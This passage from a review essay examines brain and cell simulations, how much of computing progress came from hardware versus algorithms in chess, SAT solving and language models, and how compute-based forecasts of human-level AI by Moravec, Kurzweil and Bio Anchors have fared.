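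These tests mainly covered two well-studied behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the simulated ones are silent until something activates them. The model also has no body and leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons. Separate projects have built simulated flies that walk and fly, but those mostly use controllers trained to copy the movements instead of the wiring map.

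In a second fly model, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used partial maps to fix the connections of about 45,000 visual neurons, then trained the unknown cell and synapse properties on detecting motion in films. The model's neurons developed responses that experimenters had already measured in flies. This success depended heavily on having the correct wiring and knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

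The mouse cortex simulation of 2025, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, is far larger, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (Dueweke, 2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. According to GeekWire (2025), one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute, whereas models this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time.

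The simulated cortex was in a resting state. It couldn't rewire its connections, lacked neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond), and had only a crude version of the senses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that a working simulation "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." He thinks a macaque's brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

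Simulations reached human-scale neuron counts before exaflop machines existed. A team led by Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a cerebellum, the part of the brain that fine-tunes movement, with 68 billion neurons on Japan's 11-petaflop K computer. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. When the team tested it on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, the output neurons fired 50 to 80 times a second. Rates measured in various animals range from 20 to 100, so falling within that range is a loose test.

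Researchers at Fudan University in China then simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls this the closest thing yet to a true model of the human brain, but says no existing model has all the components an emulation needs. The Fudan model has 47.8 trillion synapses, between a twentieth and a half of the estimated number in a human brain. Each GPU has 16 gigabytes of memory, so there are less than five bytes per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains.

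The Fudan team took the wiring from brain scans, which show bundles of fibres but no individual synapses, and adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's fMRI signal. The match was good, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But fMRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it can't show whether individual neurons behave correctly.

| Model | Neurons simulated | Type of neuron | Evidence that it behaves like the animal |
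|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 2024 | 136 of about 300 | branching | crawls in a zigzag towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly, 2024 | 127,400 | point | 91% of 164 predictions, mainly on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | branching | resting activity only |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | point | one eye reflex, within a wide range |
| Human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | point | fitted to brain scans |

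The evidence is best for the fly, where researchers can switch off a chosen neuron in the living animal and test the model's prediction. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is not a fully independent appraisal of these models, because Shiu and Arkhipov, who worked on them, also co-wrote the report.

The large runs also allow a rough check of the roadmap's estimate of required compute, but only for running a model, not for making it accurate. For a network with as many synapses as Yamazaki's cerebellum model, the roadmap implies about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At peak speed, the K computer would have performed 6.5 × 10^18 operations per simulated second. If the program used between 5% and 100% of that speed, the roadmap's estimate was roughly 100 to 1,000 times too low, a compute error of −2 to −3.

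For a whole mouse brain with branching neurons, the roadmap implies 10^19 FLOP/s. Fugaku could have performed at most 1.4 × 10^19 operations per simulated second of cortex, or 10^20 if scaled up to the whole brain by neuron count. The compute error is therefore −1 or better, and close to zero if the program ran at 5 to 10% of the machine's maximum speed. Scaling by neuron count probably overstates the work, because most neurons outside the cortex are in the cerebellum and many of those are small.

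### The worm with a complete map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* helps separate a lack of computing power from other obstacles to simulating a nervous system. It is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after some 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. Simulating all its neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley models of 100 compartments each would take about 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, half the speed of the fastest computer in 1993.

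A faithful simulation of the worm still doesn't exist. The volunteer project OpenWorm started in 2011 and has produced a worm that crawls, but in its model the neurons drive the body without any feedback from the senses. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback. Its simulated worm senses a chemical and crawls towards it in a zigzag, and its movement changes what it senses. However, the model includes only 136 neurons, and the team fitted the synapses' properties to make the network's activity match recordings. The simulated worm doesn't learn, sleep, search for food or do most of what a real worm does.

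Several kinds of measurement are missing:

- **Electrical properties.** Researchers have recorded directly from only a few of the worm's cell types. BAAIWorm's team checked five neurons against such recordings and assigned properties to the others by grouping them with similar cells. OpenWorm borrowed values for many ion channels from other species.
- **Synapse strength and timing.** The map shows where a synapse is, but not how strongly or how quickly it acts.
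- **Electrical junctions.** Some neurons pass current directly to each other through gap junctions, which electron microscopes often miss.
- **Chemical signals outside the wiring.** The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on neurons with no synapse between them. Researchers have identified 461 pairings of peptide and receptor, but no simulation includes them.
- **Activity of the whole nervous system.** No recording covers 90% of the neurons at once. One of the best data sets follows about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, at fewer than two images a second and for 16 minutes per worm.

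Signals outside the wiring matter a good deal. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that combines measurements from many worms may match none of them.

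Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to predict worms' neural activity without modelling the underlying biology. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions held for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Based on how quickly errors fell as data increased, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. The estimate does not cover computing power.

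The worm may show that brains are hard to simulate, or only that nobody has paid for the measurements. Either way, a faster computer would not have helped. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no institute is dedicated to the worm. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. That is a modest amount of work compared with the €600 million Human Brain Project. The worm may also be unusually hard to simulate, because many of its neurons don't spike and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside the wiring.

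### Simulating a whole cell

Models of single cells have run into the same problem. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford University published the first model to include every known gene of an organism, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. They divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modelled each with its own mathematical method, exchanging results between processes after each simulated second. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

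The model required more than 1,900 measured values, which the team collected from over 900 publications, many of them about other bacteria. It predicted which genes the cell can't live without with 79% accuracy, but answering "essential" every time would have scored about the same, because experiments had classed about 79% of the protein-coding genes as essential. The errors were still useful, because when simulated mutants grew at the wrong speed, the team could trace some of the differences to wrong values for particular enzymes.

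Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute took a different approach and made a simpler cell. They removed genes from a related bacterium until it had barely enough left to live. The version they announced in 2016 had 473 genes, and nobody knew what 149 of them did. Its successor, JCVI-syn3A, has a few more genes and divides more regularly. Researchers have since worked out what some of the unknown genes do, but they can't simulate processes that nobody has recognised.

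In 2022, Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois simulated the first 20 minutes of JCVI-syn3A's 105-minute life cycle in three dimensions. By 2025 the group had simulated the complete cycle, including DNA replication and cell division. The results agreed with the cell's measured doubling time, number of ribosomes (which make its proteins) and RNA lifetimes. These simulations follow molecules and reactions, which takes far less computation than the atom-by-atom simulation of *E. coli* in the 2006 forecast, and each run took only days on a few GPUs.

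This is much closer to a faithful copy than any existing model of the worm's nervous system. The model still relies on measurements for some of what it appears to predict. Microscope images of real cells constrain how the simulated membrane grows and changes shape, so cell division is partly an input. A harder test would be to predict how the cell responds to conditions the team did not use when building the model.

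### Whether fidelity was the right target

Some researchers never wanted a faithful copy of the brain. Scientific American observed that building a cat's brain may be neither necessary nor desirable, "since we already have fully functional cats". Modha wanted a better computer and needed the brain only as a source of ideas. He described a "brain in a shoebox" with 10 billion synapses that would use less than a kilowatt. Brain-based estimates of the computing power AI needs also assume that a faithful copy is unnecessary, since they count the brain's operations without any plan to copy its wiring.

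Markram's 2008 forecast gives this argument some support. If the target was a computer that talks, learned language models reached it in the early 2020s, a few years late, without simulating neurons. But Markram meant that Blue Brain's simulated tissue would talk, and his project's scientific purpose was to find out how the brain works, so the language models succeeded at a different task, as AlphaFold 2 did with protein folding.

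Learned models can also be useful within neuroscience. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network, without a wiring map, on 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicted how those neurons responded to films it had not been trained on, and its central part also worked for new mice after the team refitted the connections to their neurons. Such a model may be enough for predicting how a mouse's visual cortex will respond to an image.

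The network isn't enough for someone who wants to know how a drug that blocks one type of ion channel will affect the brain, because it has no ion channels to block. Zanichelli and colleagues give another example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

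## How much of the gain came from hardware and how much from algorithms

In chess, weather forecasting and protein science, machines and programs improved over the same decades, so the date of a success doesn't show which contributed more. Researchers have tried to estimate each one's share of the gain by comparing past results with the computing power used, by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, and by tracking how many operations a fixed task needs.

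### What a regression can show

Thompson and colleagues compared AlphaGo's hardware with Deep Blue's and also collected records from five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. It is 1 when every point lies on the line.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold computing power | Observations | R² |
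|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 31 | 0.88 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 104 | 0.49 |
| Weather, three days ahead | temperature error | −0.33 °F | 22 | 0.94 |
| Weather, seven days ahead | temperature error | −0.30 °F | 18 | 0.73 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 33 | 0.85 |
| Protein structure | similarity to the measured shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 5 | 0.87 |

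MIT News reported that computing power can explain between 49 and 94% of the improvements in these fields, and the paper's conclusion makes a similar statement. But R² measures how closely the points follow a line, which is not a share of the credit. Suppose that every seven years chess machines become ten times faster, which adds 120 rating points, while better programming adds another 120. A line through the ratings would rise 240 points per tenfold gain in speed and fit almost perfectly, although hardware produced only half of the improvement:

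measured slope = gain from tenfold hardware + gain from algorithms in the time hardware takes to grow tenfold

In the weather data, the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the forecasters' computing power, so anything else that improved steadily would fit the forecast errors about as well as computing power does. Three-day errors fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017, while computing power grew by about 8.1 orders of magnitude. At 0.33 degrees per order of magnitude, that growth would account for 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees. This leaves almost nothing for satellites or better-prepared starting data, which is hard to believe.

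The oil and protein results are weaker still. According to the fit, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without extra computing, as easy wells ran out. It is hard to separate two large opposite trends with 33 observations, and the study dropped three other oil companies for lack of good data. For proteins, the study found only five usable figures for computing power in about 200 papers, and one of those, for the first AlphaFold, is an estimate made by multiplying another program's figure by four.

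Thompson and his co-authors argue that more computing power caused the gains. They point out that weather services test whether a longer run improves a forecast before asking for a bigger machine, and that owners would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that more computing power helps, but they don't establish how much of the past gain it produced. Thompson and his co-authors concede that their figure implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

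### New chess programs on old machines

Running a newer program at the speed of older machines separates the two causes more directly. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, could examine. Its rating at each speed was estimated from thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. The rating fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850, at 68 million instructions a second. An ordinary 486 computer from 1994 could run 70 million, so with Stockfish 8 it would have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

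A year later, Hippke revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of their general instruction rates. By this estimate, Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997. Contemporary programs did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

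The new date is uncertain too. In Hippke's table, Stockfish needs roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at 2850, or about 3,600 positions a second at the 22.5 seconds per move he assumed. That speed falls between his figures for a 386 from 1989 and a Pentium from 1995, which suggests a date closer to the original one. Hippke also kept the memory at its modern size. But an error of a few years hardly changes the comparison with Deep Blue, which searched more than 250,000 times as many positions per move, assuming it took three minutes per move.

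Hippke then did the reverse and ran an old program on new hardware. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish on the same computer. That result was too lopsided to measure the gap, so *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good home processors became eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years, and the old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one. Hardware therefore contributed 0.9 orders of magnitude and software 1.5.

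Running the old version eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points. The total gain was 379 points on a list that rates many programs, or 631 when Stockfish versions played only each other. Hardware therefore produced 30 to 50% of the gain and algorithms 50 to 70%. These tests used games of 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

### Why the two chess results disagree

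The R² of 88% for computing power differs from the hardware share of 30 to 50% partly because the first measures how well a regression fits the data and the second is a share of a gain. The regression also covers a longer period, from 1957 to 2019, including the years when teams moved to ever larger machines, while Hippke's comparison covers eight years of home computers. For chess, Thompson and his co-authors measured computing power in positions per second, which a programmer can also raise by writing faster code for the same machine.

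The rest of the conflict comes from improvements that only help on fast machines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A regression attributes the gain from this adaptation to hardware, because the adaptation arrives along with faster machines. A test that runs an old program on a new machine attributes the same gain to software, because the old program lacks the adaptation.

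Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8 show why adaptation matters:

| Positions per move | Rating gained from 16 times the search |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 |

An unchanged chess program gains less and less from extra speed, yet across the history of computer chess each tenfold increase in speed went with a gain of about 240 rating points. The gains stayed steady because programmers rewrote their programs for the machines they had. Faster computers made those rewrites worthwhile, so the whole gain can't be credited to either hardware or algorithms alone.

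### The SAT solver experiment

Running old and new programs on both old and new machines can measure how much of the gain needed new hardware and new algorithms together. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one dated from 2019.

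| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, so 70 problems needed both. Hardware's share of the gain is 70% if it gets credit for all 70, 20% if algorithms do, and 45% if the credit is split evenly. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which is fair, though any single percentage depends on how those 70 problems are divided.

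Some solvers gained little or nothing from the faster computer. Fichte's team ran programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that represent successive generations of solver. His plain backtracking solver, which tries values and retreats when they fail, solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one. A later type, which records why a combination failed so that it can avoid similar failures, went from 31 to 98. When a preprocessor simplified the formulas first, backtracking gained much more from the new hardware, rising from four to 45.

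New solvers can also perform poorly on old machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT competition, solved the most problems on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one. The other two modern solvers each solved more there, and the best of the old solvers solved more on the new computer. Fichte and his co-authors suspect that tuning to modern hardware was the cause, though they had no firm explanation. The experiment was also limited to 200 problems, and the modern solvers had solved almost all of them, so harder problems might have shown an even larger overlap.

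### Operations for a fixed task

Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so algorithms supplied a third to a half of the total gain. The domains were SAT solvers, chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some forms of machine learning. Progress came in small steps and was fairly smooth over the years.

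These domains are not a random sample. Mixed-integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people singled it out after its performance had improved, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent. A famous claim from 2010 has a similar problem. The US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, but Sherry and Thompson point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that the supporting data came only from linear solvers.

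To get a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks to list 113 families of algorithms, each solving one exact problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. They counted an algorithm only if it lowered how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the input size, n. Going from n² steps to n, for example, cuts the number of steps a thousandfold for a thousand items and a millionfold for a million.

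| Size of the input | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Nearly half of the families hardly improved at any of these sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress came in rare jumps. Grace's smoother curves probably also reflect the many small changes that speed up a working program without altering how its number of steps grows.

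Because of this unevenness, a forecast of required compute that applies an average rate of algorithmic progress to all these problems will be too optimistic for about half of them and far too pessimistic for a few. The families exclude approximate methods and tasks without a provably correct answer, such as weather prediction.

### Language models

The best-known estimate for AI comes from the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, and that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their method has the same weakness as the regressions, since newer models also tended to be larger. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold.

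In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlapped. Adding published estimates for other techniques and better data brought the total to about 76.

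The missing factor of nearly 300 appears to depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and his co-authors define the efficiency gain as a function of the computation used:

f(C) = C ÷ (computation the new method needs to match the old method at C)

A new method can save a larger factor of computing power at harder targets and in larger training runs. Researchers found that replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, with the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed about 8-fold at an easy target score and 29-fold at a harder one. The saving would be about 77-fold at the size of training runs common in 2017.

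By 2023, typical large training runs used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that size, switching to an early Transformer would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and the amount of training text would reduce it by a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every size by a further 2.6. Together, these changes would reduce it by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction comes from the first two changes, whose effects depend on scale.

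The new estimate is 2.1-fold per year, against Epoch's 2.83-fold for the same period. Epoch's rate matches its eight-month halving time, but its total of 22,000-fold over 11 years works out to only 2.5-fold per year, so the gap between the two estimates may be smaller than the published rates suggest. The new estimate also relies on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million adjustable parameters, and a small error in how its performance grows would considerably change the result at 10^22 FLOP. Nobody has tuned an LSTM at that scale, and a well-tuned one might narrow the gap.

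If the finding holds, "algorithmic progress" can appear in the data even when no one has invented anything new. Suppose a laboratory trains the same Transformer each year with 4.1 times as much computation, the average growth for notable models. Its efficiency gain would grow about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against the previous year's Transformer. A single efficiency factor can therefore convert operations into effective compute only for a stated reference model and size of run.

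Scale may in turn have influenced which algorithms researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. With less computing power, they might have found better methods for small runs. The data can't settle this, because nobody has observed a decade of AI research with a fixed amount of computing power.

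### Why old tasks show slower gains

Algorithmic progress tends to look slow when measured against an easy, fixed target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set a new standard in 2012, with 44 times less computation. That is about 1.7-fold a year, well below the rates for language models. The tasks differ, but the same pattern appears within language models. For small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and his colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

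Measuring how much less computing a new algorithm needs to match an old result can underestimate progress, for at least two reasons. Matching an old result takes only a small run, where methods that pay off at scale have little effect. Researchers also stop trying to get old results with less computing. Christiano warns that running a new chess program on an old machine underestimates progress for this second reason, since few people still try to write the best program for a slow computer. There may also be a minimum amount of computing below which better algorithms help little. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank on the slowest machines, and doubted that any program could do much with so little computation.

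The frontier rate can also mislead in the other direction, because reaching a new result often requires a method that older programs could match only with vastly more computation, which makes the measured saving very large. Sherry and Thompson's data show the same effect outside AI. The best algorithm for finding a point's nearest neighbour is 15 times better than the first for 100 points and about four million times better for 100 million points.

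### Algorithms found by AI

AI systems can now find new algorithms themselves. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 23 November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of possible links, and "deterministic" means that the algorithm makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026) relays the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

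This is a major theoretical result, but it probably saves very few operations in practice. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites an earlier linear-time algorithm that uses random choices. Bernard Chazelle's deterministic algorithm from 2000 exceeded linear time only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most four for any network that could exist. Even methods from the 1970s exceeded linear time only by a factor of log log n, which is about five for a billion points.

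An algorithm with a better growth rate can also have a large constant. If one method takes 5n steps and another takes 1,000n, both are linear, but the first is 200 times faster. The matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990 has such a large constant that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. That seems to be unusual, because where they could reconstruct the exact number of steps, the improvement was nearly the same with the constants included. Knowing that the new spanning tree algorithm runs in linear time isn't enough to tell whether its constant is also that large.

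Other researchers cited the result later the same month in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which presents a nearly linear method for finding the shortest routes from one point to all others. The paper acknowledges help from AI models and comes with published proofs that a computer can check. AI has made this kind of search faster, since a model can produce a candidate proof and a proof checker can test it without anyone having to build anything large.

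Finding a better way to train AI is harder to speed up in the same way if the benefit appears only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. With A at 5 and T at 10, doubling A doubles capability from 50 to 100, but doubling it again changes nothing until T also grows. Gundlach and his co-authors add that a method with large benefits at scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. AI could suggest new training methods much faster than before, but researchers would still need large runs to find out which work.

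## What the record says about AI timelines based on computing power

Early forecasts of human-level AI rarely included an estimate of the computing power it would need. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over scientific research would arrive in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) found that people often exaggerate how optimistic forecasters were in that period. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, for instance, 42% put human-level machines more than 50 years away.

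John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. His student Hans Moravec came to the opposite view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that the laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow at processing images from a robot's cameras. He therefore tried to estimate the brain's computing power and the year machines would match it. Later forecasters have mostly refined that method.

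### Moravec's scale from retina to brain

Moravec started with the retina because robot vision programs could already do some of the same work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he assumed that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

retina = 1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

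The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so by this reasoning it does the work of 10^14 instructions per second.

The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the multiplier used to scale up from the retina to the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. But his 1998 paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio that would give only 10^12. Depending on the multiplier, estimates based on the same retina can differ by a factor of 100.

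Moravec used chess to check his scale for comparing computers with brains. Ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. In the book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) puts this at about 3% of human processing power. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 3% of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the scale.

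Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is weak support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because almost any percentage of that estimate below 100 would have seemed plausible. The percentage also depended on the chess programs of the day. Hippke first estimated that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov at 68 million instructions a second, less than a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He later estimated that it would need a good home computer of 1997, which is still only about one part in 200,000. AlphaGo, by contrast, had the power of more than 200 human brains on Moravec's scale, if it was 7,500 times as powerful as Deep Blue, as Thompson and his co-authors estimated. An estimate for the whole brain is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a particular task needs.

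### What Moravec forecast for 2010

*Mind Children* projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 home machine by 2030. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a series of partly imagined conversations, has Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010 and treats the prediction as a clear failure. Moravec's defenders reply that 2010 was the date for the hardware only, and point to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

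Moravec's other statements support his defenders. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he gave 2040 as the date for robots as smart as people. In 1998 he wrote that supercomputers would soon be powerful enough to match the brain but were "unlikely to be applied to that end". He argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when physicists needed it and people were plentiful. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense in the 2020s, when their computers would cost about $1,000.

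If Moravec did mean human-level AI by 2010, his forecast was more than 16 years too early. If he meant 2028 or later, it is too soon to judge. His hardware forecast did well on either reading. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10^13 operations a second, at least five years earlier than he forecast. The supercomputer ASCI White already had a higher peak speed than that in 2000, although Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers first reached it.

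Moravec expected AI researchers to have to wait for powerful computers to become cheap, because he had seen this happen before. From 1960 to 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second because laboratories bought cheaper machines and shared them among more researchers. Since then, companies have built some of the world's largest computers for AI, which he had thought unlikely.

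Moravec foresaw the split between training and use. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to process the training data, and each robot to receive a copy of the result. He did not estimate how much computation the training would take. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that equals about 32 years of computation by a human brain, using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. GPT-3 was far less capable than a 32-year-old person, so either the training method used computation much less efficiently than a brain does, or his estimate for the brain is too low.

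Moravec still thinks AI is broadly on the course he described, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave at 77. He admits that he wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular abilities, and that he did not foresee networks that would develop those abilities from data.

### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

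The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. In a 2001 forecast reported by Yudkowsky, Kurzweil said a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023 and match ten billion brains by 2049. The power of a $1,000 computer would have to grow tenfold every 2.6 years between those dates, whereas the fastest supercomputers have taken 4.4 years per tenfold increase since 1993.

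The 2023 hardware date was too early. At Frontier's price, $1,000 buys about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times less than the forecast required. If lower precision speeds up the arithmetic 24-fold, as on SoftBank's AI machine, the shortfall is still about 400-fold. The true gap is probably smaller, because home computers may offer more speed for the money than supercomputers. With the same 24-fold speedup, $1,000 buys a speed within a factor of about two or three of Moravec's 10^14. Much of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from their estimates of the brain's computing power, which nobody has been able to check.

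Kurzweil's longer-range date has not changed much. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* summarises a New York Times interview in which he said, at 76, that humanity would merge with AI by 2045. Yudkowsky recalls asking him in about 2004 why computing would keep improving at the same pace once machines could do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that this faster research was what would keep the trend going.

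### How Bio Anchors worked

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, estimated the computation needed to train a human-level system, which Moravec had left out. For the anchors based on the brain, the calculation was roughly:

training compute = FLOP per second of a brain-sized model × seconds per training example × number of examples

The seconds per example are the time horizon, meaning how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Yudkowsky quotes 10^16 FLOP/s for the model and 10^13 training steps. A horizon of one second then gives 10^29 FLOP, a million times the computation used to train GPT-3. A horizon of one day gives about 10^34 FLOP, and one year gives about 3 × 10^36.

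Cotra based another anchor on evolution, estimating that the brains of all the animals that ever lived performed about 10^45 FLOP, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. This gave a median date of about 2050.

### The report card

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed how the forecast had fared. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared the inputs to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson with later measurements by Epoch AI. Davidson's model used much the same inputs as the forecast but allowed AI to speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

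Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices fairly well. They left out the trend towards longer training runs, which also increased the computation used. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at about 200%.

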